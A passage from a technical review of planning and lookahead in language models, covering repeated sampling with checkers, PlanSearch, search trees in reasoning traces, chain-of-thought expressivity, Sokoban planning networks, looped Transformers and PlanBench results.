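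Suppose each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the checker always recognises a correct answer. Best-of-$n$ then succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The table compares this with a majority vote in the worst case, where all wrong answers agree.

| First-try accuracy | Majority vote of 5 | Best of 5 with a perfect checker | Gain with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
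| 20% | 6% | 67% | 47 points |
| 40% | 32% | 92% | 52 points |
| 60% | 68% | 99% | 39 points |
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.999% | 10 points |
| 99% | 99.999% | almost 100% | 1 point |

Extra samples can help only on problems that the model gets wrong on its first try, so they add little once the model is usually right. They also add little when accuracy is very low. With 1% accuracy, at least one of five attempts succeeds only about 5% of the time. But a small gain at each step can still matter in a long task, because errors accumulate.

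A reliable checker matters most when correct answers are rare, because it can find the one correct answer among many wrong ones, while a vote would reject it. Checkers that make mistakes are much less useful. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

With 20% first-try accuracy and a checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten, 71% of accepted answers are correct. Drawing more samples can't raise this share, because the checker can't distinguish the wrong answers it accepts from the correct ones.

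### Searching over ideas for a program

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is far from true in practice. Wang and colleagues tested four models on competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Each model solved about 40% of the problems on the first try and between 53% and 61% within 200 attempts. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 40% chance of success, ten attempts would solve more than 99% of them. The models solved some problems easily and kept failing others, often by writing slight variations of the same program.

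The researchers suspected that the models needed different ideas more than different code. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini write five short solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. The success rate for each sketch tended towards 0% or 100%, so success depended mostly on the sketch. In another experiment, a description of a correct solution improved accuracy significantly, even when only about ten tokens long.

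Their method, PlanSearch, therefore varies the ideas before any code exists:

1. The model writes several observations about the problem, typically three to six, such as "use binary search".
2. A program forms every combination of up to two observations, and the model derives further observations from each combination.
3. The model turns combinations of the new observations into solution sketches. It then receives the instruction that each sketch is wrong and writes another.
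4. The model converts every sketch into pseudocode and then into a working program.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. In a simpler version, IdeaSearch, the model writes one sketch at a time and a separate copy of the model implements it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passes all the tests.

| Model | 1 attempt | 200 ordinary attempts | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
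|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

With PlanSearch, GPT-4o-mini needed only four attempts to beat the larger models' first tries, so extra computation during use made up for its smaller size. Methods that produced more varied ideas also gained more from extra attempts. For several models, though, PlanSearch made any single attempt less likely to succeed, because it tried more ideas that didn't work.

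OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, benefited a lot from repeated ordinary attempts but hardly at all from PlanSearch. It had less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because PlanSearch solved nearly half of the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed in 200 ordinary attempts and only about one in twenty of those that o1-mini had failed. Perhaps o1-mini's own reasoning already explored different ideas, or the remaining problems were too hard for it.

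All the results for 200 attempts assume a perfect checker. Programming nearly has one, since a computer can run each program on test cases. There is no such test for a poem or a business strategy, so the benefit of generating many alternatives depends on how well someone can choose among them.

### Alternatives in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can produce and compare options within a single answer. *ReJump* (2025) converts this reasoning into a tree whose nodes are the intermediate steps, and records how the model moves between them, including when it returns to check a step (verification) or to try another path (backtracking). Models with similar accuracy can explore these trees differently, so a benchmark score doesn't measure how much a model considered.

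*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the options a model writes down affect its choice. The study used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to know good moves from their training text.

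The tournament had 27 entrants, counting some models separately at different reasoning settings, and every pair played four games. Many companies provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covered the 14 entrants whose full reasoning was available. It used 9,696 reasoning traces from 1,092 games. GPT-5 read each trace and extracted a tree of the moves the entrant had explicitly considered. A ply is one move by one player, so a tree with the entrant's move, the opponent's reply and the entrant's next move is three plies deep.

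The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, and entrants ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. In earlier research, people playing the same game searched an estimated 4 to 6 plies deep, with experts looking further ahead. The comparison is only approximate because researchers inferred the human depths from players' moves, without any record of their thoughts.

Entrants that considered more moves won more often. A single model, GPT-OSS-120B, also built larger trees and won more games when allowed to reason for longer. Chen and colleagues then separated breadth, the number of first moves considered, from depth. Breadth predicted the win rate, but depth had no detectable effect once they controlled for breadth. This analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of depth, because there were only 14 entrants and those that searched more broadly also tended to search deeper.

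### Whether deeper moves affect the choice

Next, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move from the model's own tree. They scored board positions with a formula that counts features such as three pieces in a row, and compared two rules for using the scores. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best available move. The myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each candidate move.

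Suppose a move makes three in a row but lets the opponent start an unstoppable attack two moves later. If the model has written out that attack, the full-tree rule would reject the move, but the myopic rule might still choose it.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough data. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A third rule could give deeper positions any weight between zero and one, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every entrant. With a more general scoring formula, three entrants had weights of 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, so a few models may have partly used deeper positions.

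The comparison may also have been biased against the full-tree rule. Most candidate moves in these trees have no replies attached, so the rule scores some moves after the opponent's best listed reply and others before any reply. This can make the moves that a model examined most closely look worse. The scoring formula adjusted for whose turn it was, but this may not have removed the problem.

The pruning experiment tested the effect of the written reasoning more directly. For three models, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of a trace, gave the rest back to the model and had it choose again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so the model couldn't repeat it. They then removed the whole branch about either the chosen move or the most-discussed rejected move, and restored some of its paragraphs in stages. The table shows how often the move changed for each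 model.

| Text removed | Branch of the chosen move | Largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Same, but with first-move paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Same, but with opponent-reply paragraphs restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The discussion of the chosen move mattered, but putting back the paragraphs about the move itself was almost enough to restore the original choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deeper lookahead without acting on it.

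That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. After exploring a long sequence, a model might write "this move looks strong" in a paragraph that names only the first move. Restoring the first-move paragraphs could then also restore the result of the deeper search, even with the search itself still missing. Removing a rejected branch is also a weak test of comparison, because the model should choose the same move whether or not the text includes the rejected one. A stronger test would rewrite a deep part of the chosen move's branch so that the move leads to defeat, update any verdict based on that part, and check whether the model switches to another move.

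GPT-5 seems to have extracted the trees fairly reliably. On 140 traces that a person also converted by hand, it found the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and exactly the same tree in 75%. It missed more nodes at greater depths, but it added incorrect ones at a similar rate, so these errors don't explain why the trees were shallow. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only one game and models from 2025 or earlier, and leaves out the reasoning of entrants such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

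Ignoring deep moves could be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may predict later positions less accurately, in which case relying on those positions could make play worse. If so, more accurate prediction would make lookahead more useful. But language models can learn to use lookahead. Schultz and colleagues' game-playing model, which learned from the records of a search program, played better when it wrote larger search trees.

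Written traces also leave out any comparison that happens in hidden states, and sometimes the choice comes before the writing. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. Probes could predict the decision from hidden states before the model wrote any reasoning, and changing those states could reverse the decision. When the choice comes first, the options in the written reasoning may have little effect on it. In four-in-a-row, by contrast, deleting the discussion of the chosen move changed the result in at least a third of cases for two of the three models, and in nearly a third for the other.

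## What working memory can and cannot replace

Bubeck and colleagues attributed GPT-4's failures to a lack of both planning and working memory. If the lack of memory was the real cause, a model with enough of it might not need lookahead. But "memory" can refer to two resources. Storage is how much information a system can hold during a task. Serial computation is how many steps it can run when each step depends on the result of the last. Someone with a huge blackboard and ten seconds to use it has a lot of storage but can't do much serial computation.

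### Storage and serial steps

The places where a language model can keep intermediate results differ in how much of each resource they provide.

| Store | What it holds | Dependent steps it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The prompt and everything written so far, up to a limit | None by itself |
| Cached hidden states | A long list of numbers per layer for every token in the context | None beyond the number of layers |
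| Written notes | One more token per forward pass | One forward pass per token |
| Recurrent state | A fixed set of numbers that the network keeps updating | One update per step |
| External memory, such as files | Almost unlimited text or data | None, unless the model or a program works on it |

Cached hidden states give a Transformer more memory but do not increase the number of dependent steps it can do in a row. Later tokens can read the hidden states of earlier ones, which together can hold a great deal of information. However, the fifth layer at any position can read only what the fourth layer produced at that position and earlier ones. Each step that depends on the previous one therefore needs another layer, so a 40-layer model can do only about 40 such steps in a row, whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000. Wu and colleagues' models calculated sines in advance, which moved work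 to earlier positions but did not lengthen the longest possible chain of steps.

Writing a token gets around this limit because the token enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

Early studies of ChatGPT's working memory used the n-back test from psychology, in which the subject judges whether the current item matches the one $n$ places earlier. This mostly tests storage and retrieval, so a good score is weak evidence of how many dependent steps a model can run.

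Too little storage can still prevent lookahead. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes an earlier method, Stream of Search, that trains language models on written records of search programs running. An exhaustive search can produce a record too long for the context window, so the method used more selective searches, which shortened the records but reduced performance.

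### What fits in one forward pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a coin under the third. Shuffle A moves the cups in positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to positions 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. Shuffle B moves them to positions 4, 3, 1, 5 and 2. If someone performs A, B, A and B, the coin goes from position 3 to 5, then 2, 1 and 4. If they perform B, A, B and A, it ends up back in position 3, so the order matters.

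A model that writes down the coin's position after every shuffle needs only one lookup per token. If it writes nothing down, it has to do the whole calculation within its layers. It doesn't need a layer for every shuffle, because two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. A network could combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would be enough for 1,000 shuffles. Saparov and colleagues' networks did something similar when they merged sets of reachable nodes. A fixed number of layers can therefore handle quite long sequences, but not sequences of any length.

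Parity is easier because order doesn't matter. A network can count every occurrence of a digit at once and then check whether the total is odd. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that even a one-layer Transformer can learn parity. Xu and colleagues' models may have had to count in writing because they hadn't learned this parallel method, so their need to count doesn't show that the task is impossible in one forward pass.

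The formal limit applies to networks whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Li and colleagues proved that if such a network also calculates with a fixed number of digits, one forward pass can compute only what a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can. Such circuits can't compute parity on arbitrarily long inputs. Somewhat more precise networks correspond to circuits that can also take majority votes, which is enough for parity. Complexity theorists widely believe that even these stronger circuits can't follow the five cups, but nobody has proved it.

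### What written steps add

Li and colleagues also proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, each the output of one gate. For each token, the network looks up the two earlier values that the gate needs, combines them and writes the result. Each forward pass has to compute only one gate, however deep the circuit is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different numbers of written steps add. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t$ the number of written steps, which can depend on $n$. $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some Transformer can solve with about $t$ steps. $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}(t)$ are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve with about $t$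 steps or $t$ cells of storage. Their result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t)\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t)\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t+\log n)$$

The left side means that $t$ written tokens can do the work of $t$ computer steps. The right side limits what the tokens can achieve, because a short chain of thought provides little storage. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a second upper limit of roughly $t^2+n^2$ computer steps.

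| Written steps | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Very little |
| About $n$ | Tracking any system with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About $n^2$ | Checking whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Every problem a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of $n$ |

Li and colleagues' proof shows why a few written steps add so little. Ten yes-or-no notes have only 1,024 possible combinations. A network could try all of them in parallel during one forward pass and keep the consistent one, so it gains nothing by writing the notes down.

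The route-checking result matters most for lookahead, because finding a path requires knowing which points lead to the goal. But many planning problems have far too many possible sequences for a model to write them all out, so it still needs a good way to choose which ones to examine.

The theorems on the limits of a single pass apply as inputs grow without bound, while real inputs have a maximum length. Some of them also depend on unproved conjectures about circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified Transformer, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length. Above all, the positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and on the path-star puzzle training often didn't.

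Li and colleagues therefore also trained small Transformers on problems like the five cups. Training on written steps gives a network more information than training on answers alone, so they included control networks that learned to predict the same intermediate results but couldn't use them as input. Even shallow networks solved the shuffling task when they could use their written steps, while accuracy without them mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. Written steps similarly helped with repeated squaring and computing the output of a logic circuit.

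### Filler tokens and immediate answers

If written steps help because they provide serial computation, meaningless tokens shouldn't work as well. A row of dots gives the network more positions to compute with, but another dot gives the next forward pass no new information. Li and colleagues use this reasoning to explain a 2022 experiment in which models that wrote dots before answering did no better than models that answered immediately.

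Extra positions can still help when a network can divide the work among them. For example, Noci and colleagues found that blank tokens helped with small Sudokus but not full-size ones. They had trained their networks with these tokens, whereas the models in the 2022 experiment were only instructed to write dots.

Without written reasoning, even the large models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task could reliably add only a few numbers in one turn. A network could in principle look up all the numbers at once and add them in parallel, so the models failed well short of the theoretical limit. This suggests that written steps also help by breaking a task into pieces that a model has already learned to handle.

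### A recurrent network that learned to plan

The best evidence of how a network uses working memory comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban. They gave it no search program and no simulator for trying out moves. Its recurrent state was a grid matching the board, so each square had its own set of numbers. Before each move, the network ran the same three layers three times, and it carried its state over to the next move.

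After a billion training steps, the recurrent grid network solved 99% of new levels. A deep network with no recurrent state solved 96%, and I2A, an earlier system designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%. A recurrent network without the grid layout solved 74%, so recurrence alone wasn't enough. The grid network also performed well on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

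Guez and colleagues then made the network wait up to ten steps at the start of a level. It received no new information but solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The network without the grid layout didn't improve. The improvement is consistent with planning, but a collection of learned tricks might also work better with extra time.

The network solved fewer of the hardest levels than a tree search did. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller version solved 94% in 10 hours. Simulating moves also helped early in training. The agent in *Thinker* (2023) learns a model of the game and uses it to try out moves. After 20 million steps, the agent solved 88% of levels, compared with 80% for Guez and colleagues' network.

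In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network plans. They trained probes to predict how the player would next enter each square and which way a box would next leave it. The probes did much better when given the network's hidden states than when given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at the same time.

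Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route, so they changed its hidden states to represent the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of levels, and a box took the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar strength succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, which indicates that the represented routes affected what the network did.

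They also found evidence of planning in a network with no recurrent state. If a fixed stack of layers provides enough serial steps for a small board, a network may be able to plan without keeping any state between moves.

### Stalling, storing a plan and choosing a route

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design on ordinary, difficult levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the box went the new way about half the time. Changes that would have trapped the box tended to fail.

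Six extra thinking steps raised the network's solve rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. Thinking first let it complete more of the plan before making a move it couldn't undo.

The network had also learned to give itself more time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. These detours mostly happened near the start of a level, when its plan was worse than usual, and the plan improved faster during them than at other times. Forcing the network to wait for six steps eliminated about three-quarters of the early detours. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, the networks replaced much of the walking with waiting.

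The 2024 study found no sign that the network represented several plans at once and chose between them, but reported this negative result with low confidence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found a mechanism for doing this by examining individual parts of the hidden state. Some of these parts, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. The network's weights extend a route from square to square. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and weakens the earlier moves, so an alternative can replace it.

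In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. The network represented alternatives, and what lay at the end of a route affected whether the network made that route's first push. That comes close to planning in the strict sense. But the network favoured short routes mainly because they connected a box to a target sooner. It didn't calculate a score for each route and compare them.

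The 2025 study also tested how much the network relied on storage. At each step, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other channels cut it by only 10.5%. There were more path channels than other channels, but erasing only as many path channels as there were other channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore depended on a plan that it built over several moves and couldn't easily rebuild in one.

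More time and storage didn't remove every limit. The 2024 study adapted the network, trained on 10×10 boards, to larger ones. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, even with more time. In the 2025 study, making the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a 40×40 level. This suggests that the network had enough storage for a longer plan, but the procedure it had learned couldn't keep a long route stable.

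Sokoban suits this architecture unusually well because the network can store each part of its plan at the matching square. A language model has no such ready-made layout for a legal argument or a large program.

### Running the same layers again

A looped Transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, which adds serial computation. The hidden state from one loop becomes the input to the next, so the model can take more steps without generating extra tokens or adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes these hidden states as a latent chain of thought. The paper's model also estimates after each loop whether to stop.

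*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes two small recursive networks that apply the same idea to puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model combines two modules that update at different speeds. The Tiny Recursive Model uses one network to revise both a hidden working state and its current answer.

Looped models, which run the same few layers several times, can do well for their size. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that, on artificial reasoning tasks, they can nearly match a network that runs the same total number of layers without repeating any. It also notes that looped language models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens compete with ordinary models several times larger. But every loop takes computing power that a developer could have used for a larger model.

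Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made that comparison directly. In 116 training runs, every token passed through 20 layers. In the ordinary models, all 20 were different. The looped models had two separate layers at each end and ran a shared block in the middle two, four or eight times. Schwethelm and colleagues summarised the results with an effective number of parameters:

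$$N_{\text{eff}}=N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}}$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those in the loop, and $r$ is the number of loops. Running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if $\varphi$ were 1, and the repetitions would add nothing if it were 0. The best estimate was 0.46, which makes a block that runs four times equivalent to about 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

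At equal training compute, looping made these models worse at predicting ordinary text, but it may not hurt reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models did worse on factual knowledge but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. That would make sense if storing facts mainly requires parameters while reasoning requires more steps. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) builds this division into its design, with a shared store of knowledge that separate reasoning modules use repeatedly.

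How much a loop helps also depends on how the model learns to use it. When Schwethelm and colleagues used a common shortcut that sends training signals through only the last few loops, $\varphi$ fell to 0.38. When they gave the hidden state several parallel channels between loops, it rose to 0.65, so more storage may make each extra step more useful. Other designs may also do better with the same compute. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) proposes a recipe for achieving this and applies it to models with up to 20 billion parameters, only a fraction of which are active for each token. Sukthanker and Cameron report that looped models of this general type have beaten ordinary ones trained with the same compute.

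Adding loops to a model after its main training takes much less compute, but the gains are less reliable. Sukthanker and Cameron added them to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which increased the compute per token by about 25%. They gave matched models the same further training without loops. On two mathematics tests, looping raised the average score of the model with 0.8 billion parameters from 44.2% to 48.3%. It didn't improve the scores of the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, even on harder tests where they had plenty of room to improve.

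Part of the small model's gain from looping came from finishing more of its answers. A simple rule that stopped the model's reasoning shortly before the token limit and made it answer raised the unlooped model's score to about 54%, more than looping alone did. When both models used the rule, the looped one still led by 57.3% to 54.8%, even though the unlooped model could use the same amount of computation to write longer answers. Looping therefore helped, but a comparison without the rule would have combined its benefit with the gain from finishing more answers, which the rule could provide without looping.

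Extra passes also don't help unless the network has learned to use them. *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026) tested this in a model for spoken conversation. Replacing its trained loops with the same number of ordinary layers gave little improvement over skipping those passes. A version with six loops reasoned less accurately than one with four, partly because it was worse at following the required answer format.

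### Hidden states as written notes

Feeding hidden states back into the context also adds serial steps, as in Noci and colleagues' latent lookahead. Researchers call these states continuous thoughts, and the best-known method that uses them is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought").

A hidden state can hold much more than a word. If a model writes "turn left", it has to continue from that choice, whereas a hidden state could keep both "left" and "right" available while the network works out where each leads. Latent lookahead did better than blank tokens, which shows that trained hidden steps can help, but not that they held several routes at once. The Sokoban network provides clearer evidence that a hidden state can hold several routes, because researchers could see two routes in its state and remove the mechanism that chose between them.

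Hidden steps also let a model look ahead without writing the steps out, but they don't replace lookahead. The model still does it internally, which takes time, and people can't read the steps.

### Whether models use their own search history

A model that reasons in writing can look back at everything it has tried. This should give it an advantage over a search program that judges each position separately. For example, the model could notice that every path it has tried in one part of a maze leads to a dead end, and avoid the rest of that part.

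*LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-0.6B on three puzzles: rearranging stacks of blocks, finding a way through a grid, and Sokoban with two boxes. One version learned to write out a whole search, including dead ends, and then the solution. The other only scored possible moves, given just the current position and the goal, while an outside program stored the search tree and used the scores to decide where to continue. Both versions trained on examples from the same kind of search and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct and short searches.

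When the model abandoned a path and returned to an earlier position, the written search didn't show which position it had returned to. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a third version that numbered every position and began each step with the number of the position it continued from. They call this number a parent pointer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

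| Method | Blocks | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside program, model sees one position | 99.8 (8.6) | 100 (17.0) | 99.1 (64.1) |
| Written search, no pointers | 97.3 (8.3) | 94.9 (14.8) | 85.9 (63.5) |
| Written search with pointers | 100 (7.3) | 100 (14.3) | 89.6 (52.8) |
| Same, with illegal moves blocked | – | – | 98.9 (54.7) |

Without pointers, the model that saw the full history was no more successful than the version that saw one position at a time. Adding pointers helped it solve more puzzles and reduced the number of steps it needed. It still did worse than the outside program on Sokoban, where the program had the advantage of always calculating the result of a move correctly. Blocking illegal moves removed most of that difference.

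The model without pointers often found a solution and then failed to report it. After reinforcement learning, this accounted for 94% of its failures on the grid and 71% on Sokoban. All the necessary information was in its context, but it couldn't reliably trace the successful path back through the text. Pointers reduced the share on Sokoban to 45%. To avoid these failures, the model needed a record that was easier to follow, rather than more storage or more search.

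The experiment used one small model and puzzles with exact rules. Larger models may keep track of an unlabelled search better. The outside program also stored the search tree and avoided positions it had already visited, so the experiment compared two kinds of memory. The version given only one position did well partly because the program stored everything else.

### Memory as room for lookahead

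When the Sokoban network received more thinking steps, its plan became longer and more accurate, and the extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. If memory replaced lookahead, a network with more memory and computation should look ahead less. In this network, memory and serial computation supported lookahead instead of replacing it.

Storing a plan or strategy can remove the need to repeat lookahead. Once the Sokoban network had built part of a plan, it could keep that part instead of working it out again before every move. Meyerson and colleagues' system could solve the Towers of Hanoi without looking ahead because its prompt already contained a strategy. But the network had to work out its plan first, and a person had to work out the strategy in the prompt.

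More working memory doesn't guarantee that a model will use it to plan. The language models that played four-in-a-row wrote down later moves, but these seemed to have little effect on their choices, and Kang and colleagues' model sometimes lost track of solutions it had already found. A model also has to learn which possibilities to examine, how to keep track of them and how to use the results to choose its next step.

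## Whether explicit lookahead still helps stronger models

If better prediction can replace explicit lookahead, stronger models should gain less from lookahead. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) raises the possibility that a model benefits from search only because it is under-trained, and that more training might improve its first answers until search no longer helped. Jones similarly found that extra training reduced the amount of search a network needed in Hex, but language models face a much wider range of problems.

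To test the idea, researchers can give the same tasks to weaker and stronger models, with and without lookahead. For a model $m$ and tasks of difficulty $d$, the gain is

$$G(m,d)=A_{\text{with}}(m,d)-A_{\text{without}}(m,d)$$

where $A$ is the share of tasks solved. If prediction is replacing lookahead, the gain should shrink towards zero as models get stronger, on hard tasks as well as easy ones.

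### Why a falling gain can mislead

As with repeated sampling, the gain from lookahead will shrink on any benchmark that has become too easy. Suppose lookahead raises a weak model's score from 50% to 75% and a strong model's from 96% to 98%. The gain falls from 25 points to 2, but lookahead prevents half of the errors in both cases. If each question were one step of a longer task, those 2 points would double the length of task the strong model could complete half the time, from 17 steps to 34.

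The gain from explicit lookahead is also small when a model fails nearly every task, so on a fixed set of hard tasks the gain should rise as models improve, then fall as they approach a perfect score. A fall on one benchmark shows that the model no longer needs explicit lookahead for those tasks, but the model may still need it for harder ones, and may be looking ahead in its hidden states.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes. Turning on written reasoning made almost no difference to Google's Gemma4-31B on four tasks where its scores were already close to the maximum. With one worked example in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning than with it. These tasks need little lookahead, so the results are weak evidence about planning.

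### From GPT-4 to o1 on PlanBench

Researchers at Arizona State University created PlanBench in 2022 to test planning on problems whose answers a program can check. Its best-known task is Blocksworld, in which a model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack. The standard test has 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. Mystery Blocksworld contains the same problems but gives the objects and actions misleading names, and a later version uses random strings. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but it makes the problems look unlike anything in a model's training text.

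In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads this research, argued that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval", assembling plausible plans from remembered material without working out whether the steps fit together. He cited GPT-4's results on Blocksworld, where it solved about 30% of problems and scored much lower when the objects and actions were renamed. On his view, training a model on more planning problems only gives it more to retrieve.

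Kambhampati also doubted that models could fix the problem by criticising their own plans, because he saw no reason to think they were better at checking plans than at writing them. When a person keeps prompting a model until it succeeds, the person may be supplying the judgement. He therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, which pairs the model with a separate program that checks each plan and returns the errors.

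The table shows results from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), as percentages of problems solved with no worked example in the prompt. OpenAI trained the two o1 models to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 0.8 | – |
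| o1-preview | 98 | 53 | 37 |
| o1-mini | 57 | 19 | – |

GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems even when the researchers gave it a translation of the mystery names, so unfamiliar vocabulary alone doesn't explain the earlier models' failures. The researchers acknowledged that o1 was a different kind of system, an "approximate reasoner" instead of an approximate retriever.

But o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 of the small problems impossible, o1-preview recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54, all necessarily wrong. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A conventional planner solved every standard problem in a fraction of a second. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) combined o1 with an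 outside checker, which improved the results further and guaranteed that any plan the combined system returned was valid.

### The planning scores of 2025 and 2026

PlanBench's standard problems are now too small to distinguish the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new problems so that models couldn't have seen the solutions, and checked every plan with a validation program. The models had no tools. The table gives the number of problems solved.

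| System | Standard names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the planner, which had won one of the competition's tracks, and lost only 14 when random strings replaced the names. Its reasoning shows that it still often recognised four of the eight domains, for instance by noticing that a puzzle had the structure of Sokoban. But it lost seven problems in those four domains and seven in the other four, which suggests that it wasn't relying on retrieving familiar solutions.

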